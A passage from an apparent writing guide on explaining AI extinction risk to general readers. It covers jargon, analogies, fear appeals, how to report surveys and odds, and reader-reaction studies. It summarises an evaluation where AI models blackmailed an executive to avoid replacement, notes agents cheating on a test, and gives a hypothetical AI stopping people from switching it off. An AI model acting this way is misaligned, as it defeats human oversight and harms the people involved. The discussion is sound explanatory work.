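The plain version scores 5.2 and the original 25.4, which is higher than any school grade. But the rewrite still doesn't explain the main idea. Another commenter, who went through Cantor's sentence phrase by phrase, suspected that "convergent behavior" was a technical term with a meaning they didn't know. They were right, and the rewrite's "act alike in some ways" is no more informative. The reader needs one more sentence: "For most goals, it would help to have money and to stay switched on."

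| Text | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor's sentence | 26 | 1 | 68 | 25.4 |
| Plain version | 38 | 3 | 51 | 5.2 |
| Plain version with the missing idea | 52 | 4 | 66 | 4.5 |
| "The AI will want power." | 5 | 1 | 7 | 2.9 |

The passage is worth reading only with the missing idea, yet adding it changes the score by less than one grade. The last row is worse. An eight-year-old could read "The AI will want power" aloud, but the sentence leaves out the whole argument about why an AI would seek power and doesn't explain what "want" means. So a high score is a good reason to rewrite a sentence, but a low score doesn't show that anybody will understand it. Lang, King and colleagues (2025) sensibly assessed jargon as well as readability in *Jargon and Readability in Plain Language Summaries of Health Research*.

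### Whether to say that AI "wants" things

The best reason to say that an AI "wants" something is that the alternatives are poor. "Optimises for" is jargon, "is programmed to" is false for modern systems, and "pursues the goal of" implies just as much purpose in more words. Zhang uses "want" throughout and says that his argument requires only that AI systems be very capable, want slightly different things from us and act accordingly, not that they be evil, be conscious or hate anyone.

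The word "want" also helps people predict what a system will do. Someone told that the agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity test "wanted to pass" would have been less surprised when they cheated than someone told that the agents were predicting the next word.

The word "want" can mislead readers because most people think of wanting as a feeling. Some readers will object that a machine can't want anything, as Gowers did until recently. Others will accept the word but read too much into it. People who want things also get ambitious, resent orders and fear death, and a reader may assume that an AI would too without seeing any argument for it.

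The word "want" also blurs an important distinction. Grace's rule-following robot looks from the outside as if it wants a tidy house, and so does a system that would search for any possible way of getting one, including locking the family out. Only the second poses the kind of danger the argument depends on.

*Reasons why AIs might one day kill us all* puts "wants" in quotation marks, so readers can see that the word is in doubt but not which part of its meaning. A definition works better: "When we say that an AI wants something, we mean that it keeps working towards it and looks for another way when something blocks it." This leaves out feelings and excludes the rule-following robot. The writer can then check each later use by replacing "wants" with a description of behaviour. "The agents wanted to pass" holds up because people saw what the agents did, but "The AI will want power" doesn't,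 so the writer needs to argue for it.

### Comparisons and their limits

Comparisons save words, but each of the usual ones fits only part of the argument.

| Comparison | What it conveys | Where it misleads | A sentence that marks the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is grown, not built | Nobody writes its behaviour line by line | It sounds as if developers only watch | "Developers still choose the data and reward the behaviour they like." |
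| Evolution and humans | Selecting for one thing can produce a creature that pursues another: evolution favoured having children, and people invented contraception | Evolution has no foresight and never checks its results | "Unlike evolution, developers can test a system and retrain it." |
| Chimpanzees and humans | A more capable species can decide the fate of a weaker one without hating it | Chimpanzees didn't design humans | "Unlike chimpanzees, we can decide what to build and whether to build it." |
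| The genie | Following an instruction literally can defeat its purpose | Today's chatbots usually understand what people mean | "An AI could understand what we meant and still do something else." |
| The paperclip maximiser, an AI that turns everything into paperclips | A harmless goal can become dangerous in a very capable system | It sounds as if someone has to choose a stupid goal | "Nobody expects this goal. It shows that a clever system can have a pointless one." |

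Zhang improves on "grown, not built" by saying that AI is grown and then shaped. Before the shaping, a system might well answer a request for tax help with an obscenity, because people often reply that way in the text it learned from. The slogan leaves out the shaping, which produces the polite chatbot readers know, so they may wonder how something nobody built turned out so well behaved.

The genie causes a bigger misunderstanding. *Reasons why AIs might one day kill us all* warns that people might give an AI a bad goal, or that the AI might develop goals of its own. The genie illustrates only the first danger. A reader who remembers nothing else will conclude that the solution is to word the wish more carefully, which would not help with an AI that had developed other goals.

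Writers also use the same comparison for different claims. The contraception example uses evolution to make a point about goals, but *Reasons why AIs might one day kill us all* uses it to point out that software can improve much faster than a species can. The same piece compares us to ants, whose colony people destroy to build a road because they don't think about them. A commenter on Zhang's essay used factory-farmed pigs instead. People harm ants through indifference but harm pigs because they are useful, and it is far from clear why a superintelligence would have a use for us. A writer should decide which claim to illustrate before choosing an animal.

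One comparison for each difficult step is usually enough, followed by a sentence on where it stops applying. If an explainer uses a genie, a paperclip factory, an ant colony and a chimpanzee within five minutes, readers have to work out what each one stands for, and may remember the comparisons better than the argument.

### Tone and fear

Cantor's essay also included a paperclip story. After telling it, he wrote that surely a superintelligent machine would realise that paperclips were a stupid use of resources, then asked readers why they thought so. One reader said in the Slate Star Codex comments that she had stopped reading there because she hadn't thought so. She had grown up on science fiction and found it patronising to be told, wrongly, what she was thinking.

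Cantor answered that he had assumed most readers would have this objection, and that naming it might make the essay more persuasive to those who did. But he agreed that attributing thoughts to people seemed rude and was probably a habit worth breaking. A writer can easily avoid this by writing "Some people expect a very intelligent machine to see that this is stupid", which raises the same objection without insulting readers who don't share it.

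The same reader disliked being told what the essay was about to say. Cantor defended these announcements because they let him state his assumptions openly. That is a good aim, but a clause like "if AI can have any goal at all" does this without an announcement. But another commenter saw nothing wrong with the essay and thought it would suit a good popular science magazine.

*Reasons why AIs might one day kill us all* is ruder. It concedes that there are good reasons to object to its assumptions, but says that dismissing those assumptions completely would be "intellectually dishonest or naïve". A sceptical reader will probably take this personally. It is better to give the evidence and let readers decide how worried to be.

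An explainer about extinction may frighten people even if its tone is perfect. Most of the research on fear is about *fear appeals*, which are messages that try to frighten people into following a recommendation. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 248 samples with 27,372 participants in total. On average, fear appeals moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations, roughly enough to move somebody from the middle of a group to the 61st percentile. The paper identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. But very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones, although only 21 samples tested this. If the same is true of AI, 200 words are better used on something other than a gruesome takeover scene.

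Fear appeals have a larger effect when they assure people that the recommended action will work or that they are able to do it. Tannenbaum and colleagues estimated the effect at between 0.31 and 0.55 with either assurance, and between 0.13 and 0.29 with neither. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, used 158 comparisons to examine the two kinds of assurance separately.

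| Assurance in the message | Effect with it | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| The action works | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| You are able to do it | 0.29 | 0.31 |

So telling people that an action works seems to help, but telling them that they can do it doesn't seem to. The second result is less certain because only one study in the collection varied the two assurances independently.

This finding is hard to use honestly in an explainer about AI, because nobody can truthfully say that signing a petition prevents extinction in the way a leaflet can say that a tetanus vaccine prevents tetanus. A campaigner can describe what the action does directly, such as letting a politician know by letter that a constituent is worried, and admit that the effect on the risk is unknown. The research also may not apply to AI risk. About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín examined were about health. The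 average effect in the 11 comparisons about the environment or society, which are probably closest to AI risk, was only 0.06.

These studies also measured whether people did or thought what the message recommended, not whether they understood it. The results are therefore useful mainly for pitches. An overview recommends no action, so its writer has no reason to add more fear than the facts produce.

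### One paragraph in five drafts

This invented paragraph has all of Zhang's faults and also tells readers what they think:

> You probably think a superintelligence would be too wise to harm us. But the orthogonality thesis, which Yudkowsky has spent years defending, shows otherwise. Like a genie running a paperclip factory, a misaligned AGI will want power because of instrumental convergence, and it will build nanobots before anyone can react. OpenAI has announced a $500 billion data-centre project to get there first.

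The first step is to cut whatever doesn't support the main claim, which is that a very intelligent AI might still be dangerous. The data centres, the nanobots and Yudkowsky's career can all go:

> A superintelligence could still harm us because, according to the orthogonality thesis, a highly intelligent system can have almost any goal. A misaligned AGI, meaning one whose goals conflict with ours, will seek power because power is useful for almost any goal, an idea called instrumental convergence. For example, an AGI with the goal of making paperclips could use power to get more metal and factories.

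This is much shorter and no easier to understand. "Orthogonality thesis" and "instrumental convergence" are names for reasons, so the next draft gives the reasons instead. "Superintelligence" can stay if the piece has already defined it:

> A superintelligence could still harm us, because skill at reaching a goal doesn't make the goal a good one. An AI with the wrong goal will seek power, because money and computers help with almost any goal.

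The genie in the factory makes readers combine two stories that illustrate different things. An instruction that a real customer might give is easier to picture and sounds less like a fairy tale. The opening also has to stop guessing at the reader's thoughts:

> Skill at reaching a goal doesn't make the goal a good one, so a superintelligence could harm us, even though some people expect it to be too wise to do so. If a company tells such an AI to raise the company's profits every year for ten years, the AI will seek power, because money and computers help with almost any goal.

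The remaining problem is "will want power", which is vague about the power and much too certain about the wanting. The last draft names one thing the AI might do, gives the reason for it and says what developers can and can't do about it:

> Skill at reaching a goal doesn't make the goal a good one, so a superintelligence could harm us, even though some people expect it to be too wise for that. Suppose a company tells such an AI to raise its profits every year for ten years. The AI couldn't do that if someone switched it off, so it would have a reason to stop them. Developers can train today's systems to let people switch them off, but nobody yet knows how to check that this would work on a superintelligence.

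At 85 words, this is 23 words longer than the original. A writer short of space could cut the first sentence, since the rest of the paragraph makes sense without it.

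## Citing experts, giving odds and answering objections

The last draft of the paragraph about profits ends with the claim that nobody yet knows how to check whether a superintelligence would let people switch it off. General readers can't test that claim and have to take somebody's word for it, so the writer has to decide whom to cite and how to report that person's view without overstating or understating it.

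### What the signatories agreed to

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement is the easiest authority to cite. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for their work on deep learning. The signatories agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, but the statement includes no probability, date, cause or policy proposal. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign it, so "hundreds of experts think AI will kill us" misreports the signatories' position.

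Many people with no expertise agree with the same sentence. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed and a 2024 survey in which about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement from 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, is newer and more specific. It warns of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They don't mention extinction or ask for a slowdown itself. They know the technology well and have a financial stake in it, so an explainer should say where they work.

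Quotations from individuals are easier to misuse. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI*, a campaign page, quotes nine well-known people who are worried, including a physicist (Stephen Hawking) and several investors, and nobody who disagrees. A sceptic could make an opposing list of people like the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who called the claim that AI could destroy humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Either list would show that some prominent people hold a view, but only a survey can show how common it is.

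### Why one survey gives both 5% and 16%

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. All had recently published in leading AI journals or conferences. Everyone estimated the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome and also got one of three questions about extinction.

| What researchers estimated the chance of | Median | Mean |
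|---|---|---|
| An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% | 9% |
| AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The median is the middle answer when the answers are in order, and the mean is their total divided by the number of answers. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 40% and 80%. The median is 5% and the mean is 15.8%, mostly because of the last two answers. The real answers were similarly uneven. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of answers to the second question in the table ran from 0% to 70%.

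Both figures are correct, but an alarmed writer will be tempted to use 16% and a sceptical one 5%. If there is room for only one number, the median is the better choice because it describes a typical respondent. It hides the disagreement, though, so it should appear with a second figure when space allows: "In a 2023 survey, the middle estimate among AI researchers was a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Nearly half said at least 10%."

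That sentence keeps "or a similarly permanent loss of human power" because some respondents had outcomes other than extinction in mind. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey, its lead author warns that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can therefore mislead.

The table also shows how much a question's wording affects the answers. Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, yet the median was twice as high for the narrower question. Wording affected answers about dates even more. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation instead, they gave the same chance by 2116.

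AI Impacts describes a more extreme case from another study. Respondents saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before giving their answers in the form "1 in X". Their odds of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts doubts that the researchers' 5% hides such tiny numbers, because someone who means 0.0001% would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5. That seems right, but the gap is still a good reason not to treat 5% as a measurement.

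PauseAI's page misstates the question that researchers answered. PauseAI says that AI researchers on average see a 14% chance of very bad outcomes once someone builds an AI "vastly more intelligent than humans", and asks whether readers would board a plane that its engineers thought was 14% likely to crash. The figure matches the mean from the 2022 survey, which fell to 9% in 2023, and the median was 5% in both years. The survey question was about machines that outperform human workers, which needn't be vastly more intelligent than people. The plane comparison also overstates the respondents' ability to forecast, since engineers have long experience of which planes crash. Grace and colleagues describe their respondents as experts in AI research who may lack skill at forecasting.

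### Who answers, and what surveys ask

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in its 2023 survey. If worried researchers were more likely to reply, the results would be too high. AI Impacts tried to prevent this by paying respondents and describing the subject in the invitation only as the future of AI progress. It also checked the answers of researchers who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, since they are unlikely to have taken part out of concern. Their median was also 5%, which is good evidence that the most worried researchers didn't produce the headline figure, though it can't rule out every kind of bias.

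Some critics object to the survey's questions. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey invited speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked researchers an open question in mid-2024, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", instead of asking for probabilities. Only 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. The team's summary, Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, answers its title question with "Our survey suggests not".

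The survey doesn't support that answer, because asking people for their greatest worry can't show that they are unconcerned about everything else. The same reasoning would also mean that researchers are unconcerned about misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). O'Donovan and colleagues also put "alignment and control" in a separate category, which another 4% chose. They report a response rate of 7.6%, but this includes everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed were about 4% of those invited.

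The two surveys' headline results can be reconciled. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, 87% of researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought that good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. So most AI researchers are optimistic and few think first of extinction, but many still give it a substantial chance. An explainer can say all of this in one sentence without giving alarmed or sceptical readers fair grounds to call it slanted.

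Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, are less worried than AI experts. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which the superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with the experts' 3%. Superforecasters built that record on questions that resolve within a few years, so it is hard to know how much it counts for a forecast about 2100.

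*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace and colleagues' respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The questions differ, so the gap between the figures isn't a reliable measure of how far opinion has moved, and neither figure measures how likely a catastrophe is.

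Quoting a chatbot's odds instead of researchers' would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among people. When Kauk put the 2023 question to 241 language models, the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, with a median of 10%. These answers vary far less than the researchers' do, probably because the models were trained on the same published estimates.

### Giving odds

Scribner's Axios explainer of September 2026 lists several people's p(doom). Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, puts it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei at 10–25%, and Hinton at 10–20%. Yann LeCun, who founded AMI Labs, gives no number but thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Scribner says there is no scientific way to determine the odds, and quotes Hinton saying that people who give such figures are "really just making a wild guess".

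Putting Hinton's remark beside his number is a good decision that other writers should copy, because it warns readers not to take the decimal places seriously. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Yampolskiy at 99.9%, which would make survival ten times as likely as 99.99% does, but probably no one can estimate the risk that precisely. Hinton's number also varies. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50%. A reader who sees both of his figures can't tell whether he changed his mind or was answering different questions.

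Scribner's list is less clear about what the numbers refer to, and it gives no period for any of them. The article also has a chart in which experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities between 2025 and 2030 at 21.5%. That is close to Musk's 20%, but a probability of catastrophe can't be used as a probability of extinction, because a catastrophe can leave most people alive. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that an argument for extinction must also show why scattered populations would fail to survive and adapt.

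Explainers should state the event, the period and any condition for each probability they give. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects three researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction, which show why these details matter.

| Who | Chance of extinction | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | More than 10% | Next decade | None stated |
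| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reported) | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |

If the yearly chance stayed constant, Hubinger's 10% over a decade would be about 1% a year, and Williams's 70% over three years would be about 33% a year. Williams's yearly figure would then be more than thirty times Hubinger's, although his overall figure is only about seven times as high. Williams's estimate is also conditional, and he might give a much lower figure for a world in which governments act. Irving's estimate can't be compared in this way.

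When writers shorten an estimate, they often drop the time period first. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) left the ten-year period in Evan Hubinger's estimate out of its headline. A full version takes only one more line: "Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that he personally saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing everyone within ten years. Other experts' guesses are far lower or far higher."

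Forecasts from panels need the same care. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and forecasters, once described a result as the probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. According to *Introducing LEAP* (2025), a critic pointed out that the panel had answered a different question. The institute changed its report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to judge in 2030 that rapid progress had happened. The corrected sentence is clumsy, but it correctly presents the 23% as an expected share of votes rather than the probability of rapid progress.

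Leaving numbers out doesn't solve the problem. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader might take "meaningful" to mean 1% and another 40%.

Writers sometimes leave out doubts because they expect that admitting them will lose readers' trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, using subjects such as unemployment and migration. Giving a numerical range around a figure barely reduced trust, while saying only in words that the figure was uncertain reduced it somewhat more. The range of expert estimates, 0% to 70%, is far wider than any in those experiments, and it reflects disagreement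 about the future rather than imprecise measurement. Still, the results suggest that printing the range is better than writing "nobody really knows".

### Checking facts that age

Linch Zhang's four-step essay is careful for a short explainer, and he dates its account of AI's abilities to February 2026. Even so, five of its supporting facts show what can go wrong.

Zhang writes that in 1997 experts thought AI would need 100 years to become superhuman at Go. The source appears to be a *New York Times* article from that year, George Johnson's *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*. In it, Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who liked Go, said it might be a hundred years, or even longer, before a computer beat humans at the game. A program beat one of the world's best players 19 years later. The anecdote is good, but it gives the view of only one enthusiast, who worked outside AI.

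He also says that in 2022 the median AI researcher didn't expect AI to write simple Python functions until 2027. Grace and colleagues did include a task of this kind in their surveys, but they fitted a curve to each person's estimates, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average reached 50%. That method doesn't produce a median researcher's guess. Respondents were also estimating when a leading lab could get AI to do the task within a year if it chose to.

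Zhang uses both examples to argue that all but the most bullish forecasters have systematically underestimated AI. The record is more mixed. In 2016, researchers forecast when AI would be able to do 18 tasks, and they later pushed back the dates for 15 of them. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for benchmarks in AI research was mostly accurate. But a newer case supports Zhang. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), experts surveyed that spring predicted that by the end of the year AI could complete software tasks 3.4 hours long with 80% success. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours in May, while the survey was still open.

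Zhang's statement that AI systems often have time horizons of several hours also relies on that measure, which comes from the evaluator METR. It is the time a human expert would need for the tasks, though readers can easily mistake it for the time an AI can work unaided. It also depends on the success rate. At 80% success, the record was only 1.5 hours in April, two months after Zhang wrote, and it doubled within three weeks. By December 2026 the strongest models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so Zhang's statement went out of date in under a year.

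Zhang's claim that almost all frontier models will attempt blackmail to avoid being shut down "in many situations" is too broad. The best-known evidence is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), which gave 16 models control of email at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive planned to replace the models and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose him, in up to 96% of runs. But the researchers had deliberately left them few other ways to avoid replacement, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The result shows that models could do this under pressure, which is what Zhang's argument needs, but it doesn't show how often they would do it in ordinary use.

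Finally, Zhang says that AI accounts for about 1–3% of the US economy. He gives no source and doesn't say what he is counting, which could be spending on data centres, AI companies' sales or the value of work done with AI. In an economy of roughly $30 trillion, his range runs from $300 billion to $900 billion. The argument doesn't need the figure, so deleting it is the best fix.

| Zhang's claim | Wording that would last longer |
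|---|---|
| Experts in 1997 expected Go to take 100 years | "In 1997 one scientist thought it might take 100 years. It took 19." |
| The median researcher expected simple Python in 2027 | "Experts have underestimated some advances and overestimated others." |
| Time horizons are several hours | "In May 2026 a model could complete software tasks that take an expert about three hours, with 80% success." |
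| Almost all models attempt blackmail | "In a 2025 test designed to leave few other options, many leading models tried blackmail." |
| AI is 1–3% of the US economy | Delete |

Most of these repairs add to the sentence the date and who measured what. A claim about what "AI can currently" do may be false by the summer, but dating it, as in "In May 2026 a model could", keeps it true. Words like "now", "today" and "so far" cause the same problem. PauseAI's page says that the average prediction for an early form of human-level AI "now sits at 2026", and a reader can't tell when "now" was.

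It also helps to keep a private list of every claim that could go out of date, with its source and the date it was last checked. Claims about abilities, records and laws probably need checking every few months, and survey results whenever a new wave appears. If a claim keeps going out of date and the argument works without it, the writer should cut it.

### Sources that a stranger will accept

A student was writing a practice memo to the White House's science office about catastrophic risks from AI. The student knew the arguments but kept finding them in forum posts, and wanted sources that a government official would accept. Among other things, the student needed sources for the comparison with human evolution, for forecasts based on growing computing power, and for why alignment may be hard. One forecast from a major funder existed only as a Google Doc. The student suggested a shared spreadsheet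 matching each common claim to credible sources.

That is still a good idea, and an explainer's list of expiring claims could serve as one. Academic philosophers have since reviewed the main argument, and a journal has published the 2023 survey, which closes some of the gaps. But journals are slow. Grace and colleagues released the survey as a preprint in January 2024, and the journal version came out in October 2025, two years after the researchers had answered. Writers often have to choose between a source that looks respectable and a current one, though they can sometimes cite both.

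A forum post is a good source for what its author thinks. For a factual claim, the writer should follow the post's links to the original experiment or document. If those links lead only to another post, the claim may be no more than something a community repeats.

### Answering objections

In a 1999 meta-analysis, *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages*, Daniel O'Keefe found that texts that raised an objection and answered it were slightly more persuasive than one-sided texts. Texts that raised an objection without answering it were slightly less persuasive than one-sided texts, except in advertising, where there was no clear difference. Mike Allen had found much the same order in a 1991 meta-analysis.

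"Some experts disagree" is therefore the worst of the three options for a pitch. It also adds little to an overview, because readers learn that somebody disagrees but not why.

One of the most popular objections is that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) lay out its premises in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. According to the argument they set out, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate, helps companies steer the debate towards the future, and leads politicians to focus legislation there too. This would leave less attention for problems like misinformation, biased systems and loss of privacy. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch have criticised the focus on existential risk along these lines.

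Swoboda and colleagues reply that nobody has shown that the talk causes these effects. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains that more simply. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future harms. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, and a lack of evidence for the distraction doesn't show that there isn't any. An explainer doesn't have to settle this, because the objection is about priorities:

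> Some researchers say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI does now, such as spreading false information. They may be right, but that is a separate question from whether AI could one day threaten everyone, and governments can work on both problems.

A deeper objection is that AI is a normal technology. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the world, but over decades, because companies, hospitals and governments are slow to adopt new tools. That would give people time to adapt and to keep control through ordinary means, such as monitoring systems and restricting what they can do.

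The usual reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that electricity doesn't pursue goals. A better one is that AI companies use their own systems at once, so slow adoption by hospitals does little to slow them. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. But Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this reply and still doubt that a catastrophe would follow, because faster research inside a company doesn't automatically give an AI power outside it.

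Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel suggest that experts consider the "normal technology" view neither fringe nor settled. In spring 2026, the panel's experts gave, on average, a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be comparable to electricity's, and another 35% chance that it would be larger, comparable to that of agriculture or even the rise of humans.

Other common objections need less space.

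| Objection | A short reply | What the reply leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People would notice the danger and step in | A capable system might hide its goals, and competition makes stopping costly | Whether there would be enough visible warnings first |
| It is too far off to worry about | Nobody knows the date, and preparing takes time | How much to spend on preparing now |
| Any powerful technology can do harm | Other technologies don't act on goals of their own | Misuse of AI, which does resemble misuse of other tools |
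| AI companies are exaggerating to sell products | Many worried academics have nothing to sell | Whether the companies' own warnings deserve trust |

*Ten counter-arguments that AI is (not) an existential risk (for now)*, written by an AI researcher in 2024, combines two of these objections. It calls the risk "absolutely real" but too distant to justify slowing down, and argues that AI, like most technologies, multiplies whatever people do, for good or ill. One commenter asked whether the "foreseeable future" meant three years or a thousand, and pointed out that the field's methods had changed a lot in the previous six years and might do so again. An objection that depends on timing can go out of date, so an explainer that quotes this one should say that it is from 2024 and check whether the researcher still believes it.

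## What experiments show about readers' reactions

Most of the evidence on how readers react to fear, jargon and balance comes from research on other subjects, such as vaccines and surgical robots. Since 2016, a few researchers, campaigners and bloggers have tested texts about AI risk. Nearly all measured whether readers became more worried, but hardly any checked whether they understood the argument.

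### How far one text moves people

The largest test of complete explainers seems to be one that Scott Alexander ran in 2016. He asked roughly 3,000 readers of his blog, Slate Star Codex, to read one of five essays, assigned by the last digit of their birth date, and then rate their concern about AI risk from 1 to 10. Four of the essays were about AI risk: Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution*, a draft of Alexander's own *Superintelligence FAQ*, and essays by Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen. The fifth, given to a control group, was about whether we live in a computer simulation.

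Concern rose by an average of 0.5 points among readers of the AI essays, leaving them significantly more worried than the control group. About two thirds of the effect remained a month later. The average rating for how likely a superintelligent AI was to turn hostile rose from 6.4 to 6.8, while the rating for human-level AI arriving before 2100 rose only from 5.7 to 5.9.

These readers were unusually familiar with the debate. Only about 2% had never heard of it, and 60% said they knew it at least fairly well. One commenter pointed out that people could easily tell which essays were supposed to worry them, and might have raised their ratings to be polite to a blogger they liked. Alexander had sensibly asked only half of them for a rating beforehand, so that the rest wouldn't have an earlier number to adjust, but this doesn't rule out politeness. The one-month result is also uncertain because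 3,627 people took the first survey and only 2,347 took the second. If people who disliked the subject were less likely to return, the effect would seem to last longer than it did.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran a larger experiment with headlines instead of essays, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people in the United States and Britain for three trials and registered their hypotheses in advance. Some participants saw five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The catastrophe headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one trial and 0.25 in another. On a ten-point scale the rise was 0.31, which was no longer significant after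 correcting for the number of tests.

The trials also bear on the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI does now. People who saw the catastrophe headlines stayed more worried about present harms than about existential ones. In one trial they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this didn't recur in the next. Worry about extinction therefore doesn't seem to replace worry about present harms. Talk of extinction might still divert politicians' and funders' time and money from those harms, which a survey about headlines can't test.

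The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants the public to know more about such risks, tested news articles and videos on 500 Americans and Dutch people. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had a larger effect than articles. In a follow-up in April 2023, it showed 350 Americans seven other items, which raised concern by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-10 scale. Neither study had a control group.

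The Observatory also asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction, and counted them as more aware if they added AI or moved it up their list afterwards. On average, 40% did so in the first study. This is a weak test, since somebody who has just watched a video about AI and extinction can name AI without having changed their mind. The question works better with people who haven't just been shown anything. About 7% of participants mentioned AI unprompted in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023. The Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports the latest figure, from a survey of 300 people. So most Americans still don't think of AI when asked about extinction, and a writer can't assume that they have heard the argument.

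Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and Nate Soares surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026 for *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Soares gave a 13-minute talk based on his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience asked questions at the end. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9% among the 89 people who answered both surveys, but 61% of them didn't change their answer.

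This study also lacked a control group, and the speaker was one of the two people who reported the results. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which probably explains why their answers started at 50%. The survey asked them to assume that AI companies would go largely unimpeded, so their answers don't account for the possibility that governments might act.

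Katja Grace and Nathan Young found a much smaller change when they polled about 570 Americans on their list of arguments for AI risk, as reported in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and estimated it again. In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. If people had changed their estimates at random, a gap at least this large between the shares moving up and down would still occur roughly one time in 15.

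The studies used different scales, so the table gives each rise as a share of the scale's full range.

| Study | What people got | Control group | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slate Star Codex | A long essay | Unrelated essay | 6% |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines with opening lines | No headlines | 3–7% |
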